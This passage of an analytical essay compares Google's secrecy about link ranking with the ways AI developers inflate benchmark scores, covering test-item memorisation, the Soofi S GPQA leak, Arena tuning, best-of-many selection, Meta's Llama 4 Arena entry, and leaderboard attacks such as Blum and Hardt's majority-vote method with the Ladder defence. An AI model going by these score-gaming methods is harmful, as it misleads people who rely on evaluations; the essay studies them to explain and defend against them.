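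### Nofollow becomes a hint

Until September 2019, Google promised to ignore nofollow links in its ranking. It then announced that it would treat the tag as a hint and might use some of these links, which made the tag's effect less certain (Google, 2019). It also introduced the more specific tags "sponsored", for paid links, and "ugc", for links in user-generated content.

Google wanted the information it had been throwing away, such as the wording of nofollow links. Looking at all links also helps it recognise unnatural patterns. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms* adds that many sites had put nofollow on every link to another site. This hid good links as well as bad ones, so a defence against spam had damaged the ranking signal it was meant to protect.

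An obvious worry was that the change would encourage comment spam, since a tagged link might now count towards ranking. Google replied that it would generally still ignore such links for ranking, and that many sites also had moderators and filters. It did not say when it would make exceptions. Willison (2019) found the announcement unclear about the practical effects, and supposed that these would become part of Google's secret formula.

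The 2009 secret was a fixed rule, which site owners could have discovered with a large enough experiment. A hint is harder to work out because Google can count one nofollow link and ignore another, so a site owner who tests some links learns little about how Google treats the rest.

### The end of Toolbar PageRank

Site owners could once see a version of their PageRank. From 2000, Google's browser toolbar could show a score from 0 to 10 for any page. Google meant it to help people judge the pages they visited, but Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score* argues that search consultants were much keener users, and that the score created a market for links. Buyers could compare sellers' scores and then check whether a purchase raised their own score.

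Google never showed the exact PageRank figure it used. Moskwa (2011), in *Beyond PageRank*, a post on Google's blog for site owners, explained that the company updated the toolbar only a few times a year and sometimes lowered the displayed score of sites it suspected of spam. She wrote that the updates were too infrequent for owners to tell which of their changes had raised or lowered the score. Some owners still wanted a high displayed score, however poorly it matched the real PageRank, because nobody would buy links from their site without one.

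The toolbar's last known update was in 2013, and Google switched the scores off on April 15, 2016 (Schwartz, 2016, *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark*). Google still calculates PageRank internally. Search Engine Roundtable reported that at least two Google employees could look up a page's score, though they rarely did.

When Google removed the scores, people who traded links lost a price guide and some feedback, but they had already learnt to manage without them. In 2016 Search Engine Land predicted that link sales would continue as long as people knew Google depended on links, and that some buyers would use other companies' estimates of a site's authority. These estimates are only guesses at Google's score, but a buyer who believes them can still use them to choose a seller, so hiding an official score may simply create demand for unofficial ones.

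### A patent for confusing spammers

Google has also patented a way to give spammers misleading feedback. It first filed the patent, *Ranking documents*, in June 2005, with Ross Koningstein as the inventor, and The Domains (2012) reported the grant. Normally, if new links raise a page's score, the rise appears as soon as the search engine recalculates and publishes the score, so the spammer knows that the links worked. The patent describes a transition period in which the published score moves in some other way before it reaches its new value.

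In one version, the score moves like a weight on a spring with a damper. If R is the new score and P is the score that Google uses in the meantime, the standard equation for such a system is:

P″ = k₁(R − P) − k₂P′

Here P′ is the speed at which the score changes and P″ is its acceleration. The first term pulls P towards R, more strongly when the gap is larger, and the second slows the movement. The constants k₁ and k₂ therefore determine how long the change takes and how smooth it is. In the patent's example, the change takes about 70 days.

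Another version first moves the score in the wrong direction. Suppose a page has a score of 0.60 and new spam links should raise it by 10%, to 0.66. The score falls below 0.60 for about 20 days, then rises and settles at 0.66 after about 70 days. A spammer who checks after two weeks would conclude that the links did harm.

Google can use the spammer's reaction as evidence. Someone who sees the page's rank fall may remove the links, and someone who sees no change may add more. Google can compare the timing of these actions with that of the false rank changes it created. If they match repeatedly, somebody is probably manipulating the page. For suspicious pages, the patent suggests larger swings or random noise to provoke further reactions. Google could then investigate the page, ignore its links or lower its rank.

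The patented method goes further than keeping a rule secret. After the nofollow change, site owners went on believing what they already believed, but this method would give them a new false belief and use it to find the people who act on it. Honest owners also react to falls in ranking, so a shop that redesigns its pages, loses visitors and restores the old design would look much like a spammer. Searchers would also get worse results during the transition, since Google would be ranking some pages by scores it knew were wrong.

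A patent does not show that Google ever used the method. But the possibility that it did may affect consultants, since those who know about the patent have less reason to trust any short test.

### Published goals and secret weights

Google is much more open about what it wants to reward than about how it measures those qualities. In November 2015 it published the full version of its guidelines for search quality raters, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. These raters judge search results, and Google uses their ratings to help compare versions of its ranking system. The ratings do not directly change the rankings of the pages they cover. Google keeps the measures inside the system secret. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google measures the authority of web pages*, Google has no single measure of a page's authority and uses a variety of undisclosed ones that may differ between searches.

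Publishing the goal of a ranking formula seems safer than publishing its weights. A site owner who reads that raters value accurate, useful pages can respond by writing one, which is what Google wants, whereas an owner who knows exactly how many points a link is worth can buy as many as the page needs. Some owners will still copy the outward signs of a good page, but they can't be sure that the formula counts those signs.

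Internal Google documentation leaked in 2024 described more than 14,000 attributes that the company's search systems could store about pages, sites and links. The search consultants Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of it that May. Some attributes recorded users' clicks and a site's overall authority, both of which Google's staff had played down in public. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

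The leak gave consultants new attributes to try to raise, but the documentation did not contain the weights or show which attributes Google currently used for ranking, so a spammer would still have had to experiment. The leak probably damaged Google's credibility more than its defences because, much as with the nofollow change, what people learnt did not match what the company had told them.

### The antitrust dispute over disclosure

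Google may now have to share more data with its competitors. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its data on search users' behaviour and some from its search index. The order covers a spam score for each page but not Google's ranking algorithms. Google has objected that if the scores leaked from a competitor, spammers could use them to get past its defences.

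This objection is partly convincing. A spam score would be more useful to a spammer than a list of attribute names, because it would show which pages Google had caught. The spammer could compare them with the pages that escaped and copy the ones that escaped. But under the order, only selected companies receive the scores, so the danger depends on how well those companies protect the data. Keeping the data secret also makes it harder for rivals to build a good search engine, a problem that did not arise in the nofollow episode.

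Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that antitrust enforcers wanted the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. In October Google asked the court to overturn the finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). In the trial court, Google has accused the enforcers of demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order. The appeals court has not yet ruled, and the two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

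### What link buyers need to know

Google's argument about spam scores depends on secrecy keeping spammers from something they need, which is only partly true of link buyers. Sculpting depended on one detail of the formula, whether nofollow links count in the division, and Google could change that detail without hurting the rest of its ranking. Link buyers, however, only need to know that a link from a respected site tends to help. Google has said this since 1998 and can't make it false without giving up a signal it still uses.

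Keeping the weights secret can still make buying links less efficient, because the buyer doesn't know how much a particular link is worth or whether Google has already stopped counting links from that seller. Some buyers will decide the risk is too high. Others may buy from several sellers in case one seller's links are worthless, which means more spam for the same expected gain.

Secrecy also doesn't drive out bad sellers quickly. Consultants sold sculpting for at least a year after it stopped working, because their clients couldn't see that it had failed. Sellers of links that Google ignores benefit in the same way, because their buyers can't see that the links have no effect.

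## How AI developers raise benchmark scores

AI developers get much better feedback than people who buy links, who can rarely tell whether the links worked. Most benchmarks are public, so a developer can score a model, change its training and score it again. A developer can raise a score without a matching gain in ability by training on the test items, tuning the model to the test's style, testing many versions and publishing the best, or choosing which results to report. Developers often do these things without intending to cheat.

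### Training on the test items

People have copied popular benchmarks all over the web, so a model can memorise test items that its developer never went looking for.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, searched four public base models for memorised benchmark items. A base model has completed the first and largest stage of training, but its developer has not yet taught it to follow instructions. Researchers usually test one by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. After answering, it often writes more questions in the same format, so evaluators normally cut it off. Qin and colleagues let the models continue and compared the output with the test sets of 20 benchmarks.

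An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Paraphrases and items that already appeared in the prompt did not count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

Even so, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K. It copied the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it continued through the test set in order, and 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches. Training on single questions from scattered web pages would be unlikely to reproduce that order, so the training data probably contained whole test files.

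Qin and colleagues then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong and keeps the total number of items the same.

| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

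ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. Its OpenBookQA score drops from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items had not leaked, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. On GSM8K, it answered about 86% of the unleaked items correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Its scores on the unleaked items may be too high, since it could have memorised items that it did not write out. New questions of the same kind, such as those in GSM1k, a later counterpart to GSM8K, would give a better estimate.

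The matching rule produces both false positives and false negatives. False positives can occur on WinoGrande because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having read it. All four models matched 13–14% of WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues warn against treating this as leakage. Their Anti-Hack average still seems to penalise models for these matches. If the 20 benchmarks count equally, DeepSeek's matches on the other 19 could have lowered its average by only about 1.1 points, but it fell by 1.5.

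The rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems but adds tests and revises the reference solutions. ERNIE matched only 6.1% of it, presumably because the model had memorised the original solutions. Qin and colleagues point out that, for similar reasons, a model with no matches may still have trained on test items.

The study shows that the models memorised test items, but it doesn't show how those items got into the training data. The low figures for DeepSeek and Hy3 suggest that developers can keep most test items out. A developer can also include a whole test set by mistake.

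### The GPQA leak of July 2026

In July 2026, a publicly funded German consortium released Soofi S, a German and English language model. The consortium had deliberately trained it on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). It meant to use only the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets.

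GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has no training set, but its test questions all carry the default label "train" on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The consortium's software selected data by label, so rephrased GPQA test questions entered the training data in English and in machine-translated German. Three other benchmarks got in through the same mistake, though the consortium had not reported scores on them.

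During the phase of training that included these questions, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were tracking the score and saw nothing odd. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually, and the HumanEval score rose even more, by 18.3 points. The whole set of practice questions made up about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

The leak also produced a false selling point. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally reported that Soofi S beat an Nvidia model with the same architecture by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, and credited the consortium's choice of training data. Some of the lead may be real, but finding out how much would require retraining the model without the leaked questions.

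Outsiders found the questions shortly after the release because the consortium had published the data. Droste and colleagues then removed GPQA from the results of all 16 models they were comparing, and the order of the models stayed the same. According to The Decoder, Ellamind, a consortium partner, also confirmed the results on unpublished test data. Ellamind helped build the model, so this was not an independent check.

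To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks each dataset against an approved list and searches its training data for word sequences that also appear in the tests. The list addresses the actual cause, but the search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions because rephrasing and translation change the wording.

Like a link farm, memorised test items are an easy source of exactly what the ranking counts. But a developer can train on test items by accident, while a thousand-page link farm has to be built deliberately. If the Soofi consortium had kept its training data private, as most AI developers do, the leak of test items into that data might never have been discovered.

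### Tuning a model to the test

Training on the practice questions that the consortium did intend to use is a form of benchmark-specific tuning that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". Droste and colleagues compare their practice questions to data used by the makers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

Practice on multiple-choice questions probably helps because a model that knows a fact can still fail to match it to an option or reply with the right letter.

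A developer can train a model on the task a benchmark tests without having the benchmark in mind. Question-and-answer data, for example, makes a model more useful to users and also prepares it for tests. To outsiders, this looks the same as deliberate tuning for the benchmark.

Developers can also tune a model to what its graders prefer. On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to give each model a score similar to a chess rating. A model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

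Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model can gain from training on Arena conversations. They gave three copies of one base model equal amounts of training, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. They then tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

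The model with no Arena data won 23.5% of these comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The paper's much-quoted gain of "up to 112%" is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain is due to training data alone, as the experiment did not involve private testing of many versions, the paper's best-known subject.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to the figure because ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, which could learn to please the judge more than it pleases people. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data would help with human voters too, but doesn't show by how much.

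Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena, because scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most. The drop is weak evidence, because a model could get much better at open conversation without doing better on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

Some developers have far more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Part of the benefit of having more data may come from seeing test items in advance, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

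Tuning resembles PageRank sculpting because both redirect a fixed supply towards whatever the ranking rewards. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, Arena data replaced other training data. Unlike sculpting, which did not improve the promoted pages, tuning teaches a model at least a narrow skill.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also gain from luck. Suppose it tests n versions of a model that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it publishes the one with the most favorable error.

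Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x standard deviations, and φ(x) the normal density. The probability that all n errors are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, so the average size of the largest error, in standard deviations, is:

E(n) = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

The best of 27 equally good versions will score, on average, two standard deviations above their true level. A single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring that high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is 46%. The average gain grows slowly with the number of versions. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

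Chatbot Arena let developers test models under false names and did not publish the scores of models they never released. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models on the Arena in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Google had ten in the first three months of that year.

How much a developer gains by submitting many models and using the best score depends on σ, the standard error of each score. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the Arena twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. With a σ that large, a gap of 17 points is unsurprising, and the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high.

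LMArena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the scores show no real difference. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a developer can benefit from differences that aren't real.

LMArena's claim about the size of the effect is better supported. The random error in a score shrinks as votes accumulate. In an evenly matched contest, a win rate based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of Arena score. The standard error of the score is therefore about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's own estimate is around 11 points.

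Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another, though testing more versions should not halve the gain. LMArena also says the result depends on how widely the simulated scores varied, which Singh and colleagues chose.

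*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note apparently by the Arena team, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. It says there is no harm in a developer finding a version that really is better, because benchmarks are partly meant to help with this.

Luck seems to be a small problem on the Arena, and a temporary one, because users keep voting after a model's release. If a model receives as many new votes as it had before, the part of its score due to luck falls by half. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

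On a fixed benchmark, no new votes come in to correct an inflated score. A score of 70% on 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the best of 27 versions could score 9 points too high if their errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because versions of one model tend to get the same items right and wrong. If σ is the standard error and the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best of the 27 is about 2σ√(1 − ρ), which is 4.6 points for a correlation of 0.75.

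Real differences between versions are a harder problem than luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. A gap that wide is probably not all luck. Picking the higher scorer improves the product if Arena votes measure quality. But if voters partly reward a pleasing style, the developer is also selecting for style, which has much the same result as tuning the model to the Arena. New votes won't correct this, because new voters will have the same tastes.

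Developers can make this kind of selection without bad intent. They all have to choose between versions, and benchmarks are an obvious way to do it. Droste and colleagues, for example, discarded the last stage of Soofi S's ordinary training because it brought no clear benchmark gain. The bias appears when a developer publishes the same score it used to choose the version. Retesting the chosen version on new items would remove the effect of luck.

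Like a link farm, this method relies on many easily made copies, but its gains grow more slowly as copies are added. Doubling the number of versions from 27 to 54 raises the expected gain only from 2.0 to 2.3 standard deviations, while doubling a farm from 1,000 to 2,000 pages doubles the target's PageRank, because every page adds to it.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented them as leaders among models of their size. In a passage quoted by Willison, it also gave Maverick an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

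Testers soon discovered that the model on the Arena was not the one people could download, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of that model's contests, changed their policies and added the public version of Maverick. A week after the launch, the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

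The difference between second and 32nd place is probably too large to be luck alone. The customisation is a more likely cause, though The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often have very close scores, so a modest drop in score can move a model down many places. It is unclear how much Meta gained by testing 27 versions, because the scores of those versions are not public.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms, but the Arena's statement supports his account in at least one case. Meta's announcement was literally true because it mentioned an experimental version, but it was misleading because readers would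 expect the score to describe the released model.

The Arena first responded to Singh and colleagues by saying that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. This response disappointed Willison, because a developer can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

The two sides also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and every developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that multiple versions are allowed, which suggests the old policy was unclear. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena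 was defending its own product.

### Choosing which results to report

A developer can mislead readers by publishing only its favorable scores, even if every score is correct. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will probably win about ten by luck, so either developer could publish a chart of only the benchmarks its model won.

A model's rank also depends on which rivals it is compared with. Soofi S averages 77.3 on its English benchmarks, which puts it first of five among fully open models but fourth of five in a comparison with strong models whose weights are free to download. Droste and colleagues report both comparisons, but a press release could easily include only the first.

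Test settings can make an even larger difference. When Droste and colleagues first ran the Minerva-500 mathematics problems, their software stopped each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many answers ended before the model reached a result, and Soofi S, their own model, scored 9.8%. Without the blank-line rule and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 79.4%. Nvidia's model with the same architecture rose from 5.6% to 64.0%. Droste and colleagues reran every model with the new settings, so the comparison was fair. If they had rerun only Soofi S, its lead over Nvidia's model would have been 74 points instead of 15.

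This kind of error is easy to make by accident. A developer that sees its own model score 9.8% will look for a fault, but may accept a rival's low score without checking. Leaving out unfavourable results is usually deliberate, though the developer may sincerely believe that the omitted benchmarks are poor.

Selective reporting steers readers towards the results a developer chooses, much as sculpting steers PageRank towards the pages a site owner chooses. But Google calculates its own rankings from all the links it can see, whereas readers of a company's chart see only what the company includes. An independent leaderboard that runs every model on the same tests with the same settings prevents most selective reporting, but it can't prevent a developer from submitting a special version of a model, as Meta did.

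### Reaching first place in a combined ranking

Leaderboards often combine results from many datasets, so training on one of them raises a model's overall score only a little. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They treat the ranking as an election in which each dataset is a voter and each model a candidate. Training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top.

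If the leaderboard ranks models by their mean score, the cheapest method is simple. Let m be the number of datasets, Δ the gap between the leader's mean and the target model's, and G₁, G₂ and so on the points that the target could still gain on each dataset, from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest k for which:

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

If a model averages 60% across ten datasets and the leader averages 75%, the model needs 150 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 60% on every dataset, it can gain at most 40 points on each, so the developer must train it on four. If it scores 20% on two datasets and 70% on the other eight, its mean is still 60%, but training on the two weak ones can add 160 points, which is enough.

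Mean win rate is harder to manipulate in this way. It is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. The effect of raising a score from 20% to 100% on one dataset therefore depends only on how many places the model gains, and moving from third place to first has very little effect, however many points the score rises.

Gordienko and colleagues applied four ranking rules to real scores from 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many datasets the median model would have to train on to reach first place. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the datasets.

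| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

However, the median model is far from first place, and the developers with the most to gain are those already near the top. Three of the 22 models on MMLU could reach first place under the mean score by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with one under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 1.0% under the mean score and 0.5% under mean win rate, and pairwise majority did slightly better, at 0.3%. Mean win rate therefore still seems safer than the mean score near the top, but 22 models are too few for a firm conclusion.

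Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of datasets to train on under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem for both benchmarks. In calculating their figures, they assumed that training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100% and doesn't lower its scores on other datasets. Real training would often fall short of this, so a developer might need more datasets than the table shows.

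With mean win rate, however, adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. This was one reason why HELM switched from mean win rate to the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025.

The number of datasets is also a poor guide to how much work gaming takes. Soofi S's practice questions covered 25 benchmarks but made up only about 0.05% of the data in one training phase, and a developer who can get one subject of MMLU can usually get all 57 subjects. Training on more datasets gives outsiders more to find, but only if they can inspect the training data or get the model to reproduce it.

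## Hidden test sets

A developer can't train on test items it has never seen, so a hidden test set blocks the most direct way to raise a benchmark score. It gives less protection against tuning, since a developer who knows the subject and format can write its own practice questions. It also becomes less effective with use, because every score the evaluator reports reveals a little about the hidden answers.

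Some evaluators hide only the correct answers. On the competition website Kaggle, entrants download the test items, run their own models and submit the models' answers for scoring. Hidden sets for language models usually keep the questions secret too. Both kinds become less reliable in the same way, as entrants learn about the test from their scores.

### Scoring finished models

Suppose that the n hidden items are a random sample of a larger population of questions, and that a developer finishes k models before it sees any scores. Each model's score will differ from its true accuracy by luck. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that the chance of one score being off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives:

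ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 items and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. The margin grows like √(log k / n), slowly enough that an evaluator can safely score many finished models. It applies to all k models at once, so it still holds when a developer publishes only the best of them.

### How repeated scoring wears out a test

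The formula no longer applies when a developer sees some scores before choosing its next model. In that case the error can grow like √(k/n), which is much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. In a slightly stronger version of it, a developer facing 1,000 yes/no items does the following:

1. It submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random and notes their scores.
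2. It inverts every sheet that scored below 50%, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A sheet that scored 48% would now score 52%.
3. It answers each item by a majority vote of the 100 sheets.

The combined sheet scores about 60%. On new items it would score 50%, like any other random guess.

The scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the average sheet scores 51.3% after the inversions. About 51.3 of the 100 sheets therefore have the right answer to a typical item. That number has a standard deviation of about 5 across items, so the majority answer is right on about 60% of them. In general, the combined score is about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the normal probability from the calculation for the best of many versions. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them, and would score about 57% here.

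Combining the sheets gains much more than picking the best one:

| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best sheet | Expected score of the combined sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53% | 55% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

Serious developers don't submit random answers, but they do something similar if they keep each change that raises their score and drop each one that lowers it. Some of the changes they keep raise the score only because they happen to suit the hidden items, and these gains add up.

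Kaggle's main defences in 2015 were to limit how often entrants could submit and to round the scores. Rounding can stop the crudest attack, in which a developer changes one answer at a time, checks whether the score rises, and recovers the whole answer key after about 1,000 submissions. It does little against the majority-vote attack, which still works when scores are accurate only to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items that is about 3 percentage points, so the attack would work even if scores were rounded to whole percentages. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt calculate that this would be too fine to help on any test with fewer than 10 billion items.

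Attacks gain the most when test items have yes/no answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that attacks gain less when each item has many possible answers. With m possible answers, the main term in their limit on this gain shrinks by a factor of about √m, which is about 2 for a four-option multiple-choice test and about 32 for ImageNet, where a model must choose between 1,000 labels.

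An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting no scores until the competition is over. Kaggle does this with part of each test. It calculates the public leaderboard from some of the items during the competition, and uses the rest only once, to decide the winners. A benchmark that stays in use for years can't withhold scores until the end, because developers and the public want them while it is in use.

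### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to report a score only when it is clearly better than the last one. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as 2 percentage points.
2. It scores each submission on the hidden items without announcing the result.
3. If the score beats the best announced score by more than the step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it as the new best. It always announces the first submission's rounded score.
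4. Otherwise it announces the old best score again.

If a developer's submissions score 70.0%, 70.9%, 72.6% and 73.5%, an evaluator using a 2-point step announces 70, 70, 72 and 72. The developer doesn't learn that the second and fourth models were slightly better than the ones before them, or when a model is bad. This deprives the majority-vote attack of the information it needs, which is whether each sheet scored above or below 50%.

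The proof counts the possible histories of announced scores. With a 2-point step, the announced score can rise at most about 50 times, so a complete history is just a short list of which submissions set a new best and what the new scores were. Since a developer's next model can depend only on this history, the number of different models the developer could ever submit is limited. The evaluator can then treat all those possible models as if the developer had fixed them in advance, and apply the formula for finished models to the whole collection.

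A smaller step makes the announced scores more precise but allows more histories. With the best step size, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability and whatever strategy the developer uses. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. Scoring every submission accurately is harder, and under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can do it for many more than n² submissions.

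The guarantee is very weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, even the best step size guarantees only that the error is below about 33 points, at 95% confidence. A million items would lower that bound to about 3 points. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to improve the rate at which the bound shrinks from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test items, but this still requires a large test.

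The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments than the proof guarantees. They used a version that sets its own step, requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They attacked a simulated leaderboard of 4,000 yes/no items, using an attack adapted to work better against the Ladder. The ordinary Kaggle leaderboard soon showed large false gains, while the Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest. The top ten barely changed, and none of the differences were statistically significant. The Ladder did no harm there, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

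A developer with several accounts can get around part of this protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. This matters for AI benchmarks because Meta had 27 private models on Chatbot Arena at one time. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts bring no extra information.

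The Ladder resembles Google's old toolbar, which showed a rough PageRank score and updated it only a few times a year. Both limit what people can learn from making a change. But the Ladder's rule can be completely public, because the protection comes from how little the evaluator reports. The drawback is that an honest developer who makes a real one-point improvement may see no change in the reported score.

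### How much overfitting researchers found

The theory describes what a determined attacker could do. Three studies looked at what developers did in practice, and the first two found much less overfitting than the theory allows.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 images from Flickr, the source of the originals, and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

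The order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, within a tenth of a point of the new leader, and AlexNet stayed near the bottom. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, as each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. If developers had overfitted the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had years of earlier results to learn from.

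Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder than the originals. They recovered the old scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest images they had collected. This explanation seems right, though the comparison doesn't rule out a small amount of overfitting that affected all the models equally.

Researchers had the ImageNet images and answers and used them constantly during development, so the ImageNet result is not evidence that hiding a test works. It suggests that secrecy was hardly necessary. Blum and Hardt offer a possible reason. If developers adopt a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best, they are following the Ladder without knowing it.

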